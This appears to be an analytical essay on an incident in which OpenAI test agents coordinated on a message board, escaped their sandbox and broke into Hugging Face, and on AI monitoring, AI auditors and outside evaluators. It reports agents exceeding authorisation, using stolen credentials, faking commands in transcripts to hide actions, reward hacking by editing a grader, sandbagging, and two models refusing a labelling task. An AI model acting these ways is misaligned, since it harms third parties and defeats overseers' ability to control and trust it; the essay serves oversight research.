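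OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. By the next day agents had internet access and a new message board, and they were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether its own data was affected. OpenAI investigated its own agents and connected them to the break-in only after another security alert on 19 July.

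Each group had seen part of the problem. Taken alone, the 5 July incident looked like a damaged server, and rebuilding the server was a sensible repair. Anyone who knew about all three warnings would have seen that agents had been cooperating to get around restrictions for about six weeks and might well start again on a new server. OpenAI says the leaders handling the July incident did not know about the message board or understand its significance, but the May team and the June responders had both come across it.

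The June decision is the hardest to defend in hindsight, but it has a plausible explanation. The agents were taking a hacking test, which normally produces suspicious network activity, so a responder who traced an alert to the test would have found what looked like an innocent cause. But the activity had spread beyond the assigned targets and agents with separate tasks were working together, which should have changed the responder's mind.

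Outside commentators also focused on the response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed some warnings and failed to act on others. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* pointed to the May sighting and the June alert. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), written for security professionals, found gaps in monitoring and governance.

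### Would the monitor have helped?

Before the incident, OpenAI monitored the reasoning of most of its internal coding agents and of the models in many of its major training runs. It had concentrated on coding rather than research, and did not monitor the reasoning of the agents in the evaluations that led to the break-in.

The 99.9 percent figure from March applied only to coding traffic. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes an outside check of the system as it stood on 21 July, which tried to estimate coverage of agents' work more broadly. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) gives the estimate as roughly 75 to 94 percent of internal agent traffic. The two figures are compatible because they have different denominators, but a reader who remembered only the first would have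 greatly underestimated how much agent traffic went unmonitored.

Coverage is also only one of three things that must go right:

chance of stopping a bad run = coverage × detection × response

Detection is the chance that the monitor flags a bad run it has read, and response is the chance that somebody then stops the run. With 94 percent coverage, 98 percent detection and 50 percent response (the last figure is invented), the company would stop 46 percent of bad runs. Extending coverage to all runs would increase that share to 49 percent, while keeping coverage at 94 percent and raising response to 90 percent would increase it to 83 percent.

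The formula assumes that the unmonitored runs are no worse than the rest. At OpenAI, the unmonitored runs included a test that encouraged hacking, used an experimental model and left out the usual safeguards. A company could monitor 99 percent of its traffic and still miss most of the danger if the other 1 percent contains runs like that test.

OpenAI says that the monitoring system it had in place by late August would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. The claim is plausible, because the agents' reasoning was often blunt. One agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. But OpenAI made the claim after the event, and it had used findings from the investigation to improve how well its monitors detect this kind of behaviour. Testing a tool on cases that helped to shape it usually overstates how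 well it works, which is why parole researchers tested their tables on new prisoners.

A day's notice is also short compared with the warnings OpenAI already had. The June alert came two weeks before the break-in, and the May sighting more than six weeks before. An extra page would have prevented the break-in only if the person who received it had acted differently from the responders in June. The page might well have prevented it, because a quotation from an agent planning to use stolen credentials is harder to explain away than a network scan.

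### Thirty minutes to find an innocent explanation

OpenAI changed both what it monitors and how it responds. It now requires reasoning monitoring for all training and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For its more powerful Astra models, it also requires this monitoring for any other use with tools.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, sets out the expanded system in four automated layers:

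1. Activation probes look for warning patterns in a model's internal calculations.
2. A second model reviews the activity.
3. An AI agent investigates.
4. A further automated investigation follows.

People then respond to what the layers detect. Probes of this kind generally take little extra compute because they reuse numbers the model has already calculated, so a company can run them on far more traffic than it could review in full.

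OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something worrying, and it pages people at any hour about the most severe alerts. If the paged staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity. It is also building a way to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the page.

Under this rule, the June responders would have had to show that the activity was harmless, but at the time they apparently needed a reason to stop it. Kentucky's bail reform showed that a default alone may not be enough. The paged staff should follow OpenAI's default more consistently if a supervisor reviews each decision to continue. Otherwise, they may accept an innocent explanation as quickly as the June responders did.

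In an earlier system, OpenAI left the final decision to the user instead. After an experimental model built for long tasks misbehaved in internal use, OpenAI added a monitor that could pause the model's session and alert the user, who could resume the work if the alarm was false. In a replay of sessions in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be of low severity. The user often knows best whether an action was authorised, but may dismiss an alarm to get the work finished. For a possible break-in, it makes sense for somebody with no stake in the task to decide.

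### What AI auditors catch

The agents in the Hugging Face incident left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). Nobody can read that much, so outside investigators handed much of the reading to AI. This prompted Hall and Thompson to test how well AI models spot misbehaviour in other models' transcripts (*How reliably can AI audit AI?*, 2026).

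The AI auditors reviewed transcripts from agents doing software and research tasks. They included GPT-5, the newer GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Human reviewers had labelled some of the transcripts for misbehaviour, which was either reward hacking (getting a good score by cheating) or sandbagging (deliberately performing worse than the model can). In one case of reward hacking, an OpenAI model solving programming problems edited the function that graded it so that every answer would pass. All the auditors caught it.

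Hall and Thompson set each auditor's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5 percent of the harmless transcripts. At that setting, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80 percent of the sandbagging. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a summary of the study, gives figures of about 98 percent for reward hacking and 71 to 81 percent for sandbagging.

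The sandbagging result may not carry over to real cases. Researchers typically produced the sandbagging transcripts by telling a model to underperform and then removing the instructions from its written reasoning, so the transcripts are as artificial as the planted flaws in audit research. Two newer Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, unexpectedly refused to label the transcripts. Hall and Thompson suspect that different instructions would have worked, but they kept the wording close to an earlier study's so that the results would be comparable.

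### Fifty false alarms for every real one

Detecting 98 percent of cheating sounds excellent, but its value to a reviewer depends on how common cheating is. The share of alerts that are real is

p × d ÷ [p × d + (1 − p) × f]

where p is the share of runs that are bad, d is the share of bad runs that the monitor flags, and f is the false positive rate.

If one in 1,000 runs is bad, then in a million runs the monitor flags 980 of the 1,000 bad ones. It also flags 5 percent of the 999,000 harmless ones, or 49,950. Only about 2 percent of the 50,930 alerts are real, so a reviewer would open about 52 alerts to find one bad run. OpenTools gives a less discouraging ratio of 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. At the same error rates, that would be right if about one run in 30 were bad.

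At ten minutes each, the 50,930 alerts from a million sessions would take almost 8,500 hours to review. If OpenAI's monitor read 30 million sessions in its first five months, it read a million about every five days. To keep up, the company would have needed more than 200 full-time reviewers, who would have spent nearly all their time confirming that nothing was wrong and would very likely have developed alert fatigue.

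OpenAI avoided a flood of alerts in March, when its monitor raised about 1,000 moderate alerts across tens of millions of sessions. If that means at least 20 million sessions, the rate was no more than one alert per 20,000 sessions. A false positive rate of 5 percent would have produced about a million alerts in 20 million sessions.

If one session in 1,000 had been bad enough to deserve a moderate alert, there would have been at least 20,000 bad sessions, and 1,000 alerts could have caught no more than 5 percent of them. Either serious misbehaviour was much rarer than one in 1,000, or the monitor missed most of it. The first is quite possible, since much of the cheating in Hall and Thompson's transcripts might count as minor at OpenAI. But a company can't tell which is true from the number of alerts alone. It has to read a random sample of the sessions that raised no alert.

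Running several checks in a row can greatly reduce false alarms. The table below assumes that each check forwards 98 percent of the bad runs and 5 percent of the harmless ones it receives, and that the checks' errors are independent.

| Checks | Bad runs still flagged | Harmless runs still flagged | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 980 | 49,950 | 2% |
| Two | 960 | 2,498 | 28% |
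| Three | 941 | 125 | 88% |

Three checks would leave about 1,070 alerts for people to read instead of 50,930, but would miss 59 bad runs instead of 20. OpenAI's layers presumably rely on the same principle. These figures generously assume that the checks make unrelated mistakes. If an agent deletes files because its user asked it to in a meeting, no record of the permission exists, and every AI reviewer may flag the deletion for the same reason. Later layers help most if they can find new evidence, such as who owned the files, rather than rereading the same transcript.

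Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are not yet suitable where a company must catch nearly every case, but that they are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. The second conclusion holds better for common misbehaviour than for rare misbehaviour. One can correct the alert rate for known errors:

estimated share of bad runs = (alert rate − f) ÷ (d − f)

In the example, the alert rate is 5.093 percent, and the formula correctly estimates that 0.1 percent of runs are bad. But if the company believed the false positive rate was 5.1 percent when it was actually 5 percent, the estimate would fall slightly below zero. If 10 percent of runs were bad, the same mistake would only lower the estimate to 9.9 percent. Auditors like these could therefore track everyday cheating well, but not the rare behaviour that leads to a break-in.

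### Why the warnings led nowhere

Algorithm aversion explains little of this. OpenAI's staff had adopted a monitor across nearly all their coding work, and there is no sign that they kept it off the evaluations because they had seen it make mistakes. The June responders rejected an alert, but only after investigating it and tracing it correctly. They misjudged what it meant, which is closer to the radiologists' difficulty in combining evidence than to algorithm aversion.

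OpenAI's account contains no signs of a turf dispute between research and security teams, such as researchers objecting to security staff reading their experiments, though a company might not publish such a quarrel. In its technical report, OpenAI promised to specify which teams must respond to misbehaving models and who may pause their work. It also observed that such behaviour does not always fit existing categories of safety or security incident. Abbott's theory mostly concerns work that two groups both want, but the report suggests that nobody clearly owned this work, so a warning could pass through several people without becoming anyone's responsibility.

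Excessive trust probably did more damage, and that trust was in the sandbox rather than the monitor. OpenAI had tested the sandbox and set its limits based on the threats it understood at the time. If staff believe agents can't get out, reading the agents' reasoning seems less urgent, and an alert from inside the sandbox looks like part of the experiment. The decision to resume testing on 7 July, two days after finding that agents had taken over a server, also fits this explanation.

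Convenience and cost are harder to separate. Coding agents run in a few standard tools, so one connection gives a monitor access to a lot of traffic, while research experiments vary more. Monitoring also takes computing power that researchers could use for other things, and OpenAI says it now spends significantly more on monitoring. Since the incident, the company has paused some training, kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold and accepted significant costs and delays.

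OpenAI had shown before that it would sometimes slow down for safety. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, thezvi quotes an employee known as roon, who thought it boded well for safety that the company had taken down a "well loved system" for more testing, even though this slowed its own work. OpenAI had seen and understood the misbehaviour in that case. Before July, however, nobody in charge had connected the warnings, so the company never faced a clear choice between safety and speed.

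The responders' incentives may also have mattered. Someone who stops an evaluation immediately delays colleagues and may have to justify a false alarm, but usually hears no more about it if they let it continue. Parole boards have the opposite incentive, to err on the side of caution. This could explain why the on-call staff let the test continue even if they trusted the alert, although none of them has published an account of the decision.

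Alert fatigue would also explain it, but testing that explanation would require knowing how many alerts the responders handled in June and how many were harmless. OpenAI's monthly counts of moderate alerts don't provide these figures, because the June warning came from a separate cybersecurity tool.

It is unclear whether other AI companies do better. A member of OpenAI's monitoring team suggested in March that other companies were behind OpenAI in staffing, coverage and capability, but that opinion, though informed, is not neutral. Anthropic also monitors internal use, but comparing it or Google DeepMind with OpenAI would require data on how much of each company's coding and research experiments is monitored, how many alerts it has at each level of severity, and the share of severe alerts after which someone paused the work.

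## Outside evaluators and the right to audit an AI company

Most of what the public knows about OpenAI's monitoring comes from OpenAI or from people it chose to give access. Company safety teams, independent evaluators, government institutes and accounting firms can all claim to be the right people to check an AI company. In Abbott's terms, they are competing for a new jurisdiction. The competition is unusual because the company being examined mostly decides which of them get access.

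### Who claims the work

Company safety teams built the tests and monitors, and they already have the logs. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, has internal teams assess a model's dangerous capabilities and then the safeguards against them. Outsiders "can complement and support" both stages where appropriate. Abbott would see this as one occupation offering to let another work under it.

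Outside evaluators say they are skilled at provoking and recognizing misbehaviour, and somewhat independent of the company. METR, a nonprofit, is best known for measuring the length of tasks that AI models can complete. The podcast host Rob Wiblin describes a project METR ran with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, in which a tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic pretending to be an evil Claude and looking for a way to launch an unauthorized AI deployment there. Apollo Research specializes in studying scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend.

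Government institutes have a public mandate. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, Britain's AI Security Institute says its mission is to give governments an empirical understanding of AI safety, and claims to have one of the largest evaluation teams in the world. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a system of outside auditing, partly so that safety would not depend entirely on governments having enough expertise, staff and agility.

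Accounting and assurance firms could check whether a company's records support its statements and whether its staff follow its procedures. They could check, for example, whether OpenAI had connected its monitor to every place where agents run. Their skills would be less useful for deciding whether an agent's written reasoning is deceptive. The four assessors OpenAI named for its first embedded assessments in November 2026 all specialize in AI, and none is an accounting firm.

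### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation on 29 July 2026, ten days after linking its own agents to the Hugging Face break-in. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried it out with Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), their report, describes the investigation in unusual detail.

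The original plan was for two days on OpenAI's premises. The investigators first worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of intrusion. After they raised questions about how OpenAI had assembled the data, it invited them back for two more visits. On the last visit, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for every agent that had used the main message board. Allowing for overlap, the two sets contained about 1,300 transcripts.

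The investigators could partly check whether this set of transcripts was complete. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. From this, they concluded that the transcripts covered a bit over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board. Without this check, they would have had to trust OpenAI's word that nothing important was missing.

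The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test would score them. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, which encouraged them to look for ways to cheat. The agents had also worked out how to make a transcript show one command while they ran another. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained such fakes, and as far as the investigators could tell, all of these were small experiments.

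OpenAI set the period for investigation as 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. The main topics fell on either side of the line as follows:

| In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|
| Which models took part, and their instructions | Whether the incident was part of a wider pattern |
| What the agents did and why | How the behaviour arose in training |
| Whether they collaborated or hid their actions | Whether they would have done something worse |
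| Whether the test encouraged the behaviour | How well OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and repairs worked |

OpenAI asked for the question about the test. The investigation's dates excluded the message boards that agents had used since May and the further damage to OpenAI's systems after 13 July. The investigation therefore explains the agents' conduct far better than the company's. Only OpenAI has given a detailed account of how its staff handled the warnings in May and June.

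The investigators also could not query the main model behind the attack. OpenAI had shut it down and said its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators had to request data instead of searching OpenAI's systems, though nine researchers at the company spoke with them in some depth. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI limited the public version to thirty.

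### An unreliable reader

A person would need about 100 hours to read a transcript of two million tokens, so the investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. It often ran teams of other AI agents and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. OpenAI provided the computing for free, which would otherwise have cost about $400,000, or roughly $300 per transcript.

Wijk and colleagues warn that these AI agents were often unreliable. One missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. In a third case, an agent in the attack had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, and the AI that described this did not make clear that it was deceptive. A second AI, asked to review the episode, suggested that the first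 might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the action.

Sol had also taken part in the incident, as about 5 percent of the agents in the attack were copies of it. The investigators did not catch it lying in its analysis but doubted they would have noticed if it had. A model from another company would have been a useful cross-check, although OpenAI might have objected to a competitor's system reading its models' raw reasoning.

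The investigators thought a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the AI's errors. They used the AI anyway, because an investigation of this size would have been impossible in six days without it. This is evidence of dependence on automation rather than aversion to it. I think they were right to use the AI, but some of their findings are better supported than others. Counting the agents on a message board is fairly mechanical, but claims about the agents' motives depend more on which passages the AI selected, and the investigators could not always read enough of a transcript to check the AI's summary.

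An AI search found 96 transcripts with clear evidence of faked commands. The true number is probably higher, because the search missed several known cases, including one by the agent that founded the board. Even a perfect search might have missed a fake that left no trace in the transcript. Auditors of an AI company may therefore need records that the company's agents cannot alter, as well as better software for reading those records.

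### Access by invitation

The obvious criticism is that OpenAI chose its investigators, the dates and most of the evidence. Wijk and colleagues took no payment, but they explain in a footnote that METR depends on good relations with companies, and that they worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents. These concerns affected judgment calls during drafting and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions. Their honest admission is good evidence that voluntary access can soften a report even when the evaluators take no payment.

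Still, there is a serious case for voluntary access. It got outsiders into the company while OpenAI's own investigation was under way, and OpenAI gave them more data each time they returned. An investigator with legal powers might have waited months while lawyers argued over the same transcripts. Some secrecy is also reasonable, because details of how a model was trained could help competitors and details of a security hole could help attackers. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Security researchers commonly agree to such a delay, and it does the public little harm if it has a fixed limit.

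Secrecy and speed can explain why a passage is missing from a public report, but not why the investigators could not examine OpenAI's safeguards at all. OpenAI could have let them study the handling of the June alert and then removed the technical details from the public report.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, leaders of several AI companies promised outside evaluators more access. Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company for an extended period, with access to its systems, documents and staff. Anthropic pledged to give them the same access as an employee, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge on 12 September. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, argues that working inside a company allows evaluators deeper access under stronger security controls. GovAI wants the assessments to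 be continuous, with detailed reports at least every quarter.

Apollo Research has made a similar case from experience. Outside evaluators have often received a model only shortly before its public release, and *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests that late could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose earlier in development. Apollo's own assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, dated 9 July and listed in its *Scheming research*, found no evidence of substantially higher scheming risk than in the comparison models. That same week, other copies of Sol were on the message board. The assessment was not necessarily wrong, since Sol made up only a small part of the attack and the agents were working together under unusual conditions, but readers would have learned nothing about those conditions from it.

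Apollo's proposal is for a company to state its safety claims and for embedded evaluators to try to prove them false. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer should be able to make about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine its developers' control:

1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
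3. The model never attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors would detect subversive reasoning.

monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, extend the approach to internal monitors with six further claims. The first is that monitors cover every setting in which the company uses its agents. A single unmonitored setting disproves it, and the July security tests would have done so at OpenAI. The second is that the monitors would detect a rogue deployment. Evaluators could test this by staging one, much as METR's tester tried to do at Anthropic. The third is that the monitors themselves can be trusted, which matters because companies often build them from their own models. The investigators' doubts about Sol show how hard that might be to establish.

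Some of these claims are much easier to disprove than to confirm. If evaluators read 1,000 random agent sessions and find no attempt at subversion, as many as 3,000 in a million sessions could still contain one. Reporting that upper limit would be more useful than saying the claim had passed.

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI's program began in November with narrower terms than Altman's pledge suggested. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the main plans:

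| Assessor | Task |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Test the four claims about subversion |
| Goodfire | Study models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including any that its tests and monitors missed |
| Transluce | Review the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests |

METR may set its own priorities, but only within one reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to let METR assess its monitors again.

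Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six people would work inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish an employee's remark, for example that somebody switched off a monitor for a week, only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds independent proof. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can still report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

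Transluce accepted a stricter condition. It may examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but may not publish results about such models. OpenAI never intended to release the main model in the Hugging Face attack, so Transluce could not have discussed it in a public report under these terms. The full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI also approves Transluce's staff and decides on requests for more access, though Transluce can publish which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

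Critics also complained about assessors' limited access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees properly (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. These limits could be a serious handicap, because the most important facts about the June alert might well be in a chat between two responders or in the memory of an employee nobody thought to list.

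OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz welcomed the program, since nobody had forced OpenAI to start it, but thought it fell clearly short of Altman's pledge.

By early December, OpenAI and Apollo were publicly disagreeing about the pilot. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had reduced the scope to "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterization. It had planned the work in two stages, so some of the dispute may be about what belongs in the first. If Meinke is right, the pilot would cover only part of the first of Apollo's four claims. Nightingale's researchers thought the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding,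 according to *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026).

### Whose turf?

There is little sign that OpenAI's safety researchers led the resistance to outside evaluators. In an ordinary professional turf war they would be expected to, because outsiders were taking over some of their core work. Wijk and colleagues found the researchers they met forthcoming, and at least one safety specialist wanted outsiders to have more access. Tomek Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside groups investigating the Hugging Face attack. After OpenAI fired him and two other employees who worked on safety, Korbak called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

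The resistance seems to come from the company more than from the occupation. Trade secrets, legal exposure and embarrassment all give a company reason to limit outsiders, regardless of professional pride. Abbott's theory still helps explain the form of the compromise. Outsiders may inspect particular pieces of work, while the company chooses which pieces and makes the final judgment about whether a model is safe enough to use. Anthropic kept a similar power when it gave its auditing tool to a nonprofit.

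The evaluators also have interests at stake, since each group that argues for embedded evaluations would get work and influence from them. Apollo Research sells Watcher, a program that monitors AI agents, so it assesses monitors while competing in a related market. Mowshowitz mentions a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned OpenAI down. None of this shows that the evaluators' findings are biased, and Apollo has been willing to criticize OpenAI while working there. But accounting firms would normally face formal rules against some of these ties, which is probably the strongest argument for giving them a part in the work, or at least for adopting their rules.

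### What the law requires

American lawmakers have so far left most of these choices to the companies. California came closest to mandatory audits with SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest models hire an outside auditor every year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risks. They must also publish how much outsiders were involved in assessing each new model, but they can comply by reporting that they used none.

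New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, likewise relies on published safety plans and reports of serious incidents, and does not require an annual outside audit.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them for serious risks. A voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, calls for qualified independent evaluators as well as internal tests. A company can go without outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe as one already shown to be acceptable, or if it searches properly and finds nobody suitable. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also had the power to evaluate such models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. That power matters most when a company refuses to cooperate, because the experts would not need its invitation.

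None of these measures, as enacted, reserves the work for one occupation. The European code calls for relevant expertise and adequate security, which a nonprofit, a consultancy or an accounting firm could offer. In corporate finance, by contrast, the US Securities Act of 1933 gave accountants a protected market by requiring independent accountants to certify the financial statements of companies offering shares to the public. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, but an auditor who cannot see the books can refuse to certify the statements, and the company is then in trouble with its regulator. If OpenAI withheld evidence from Apollo, Apollo could report it, but no American law would then stop OpenAI from using or releasing the model.

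A law that made AI audits compulsory would have to define who qualifies as an auditor. If it required an accounting licence, groups like METR might end up working under accountants. If it required experience with advanced models, most eligible people would have worked for the companies they were auditing. The occupations involved have good reason to care about the wording, since a similar rule about qualifications kept anesthesiologists working alongside the Sedasys sedation machine.
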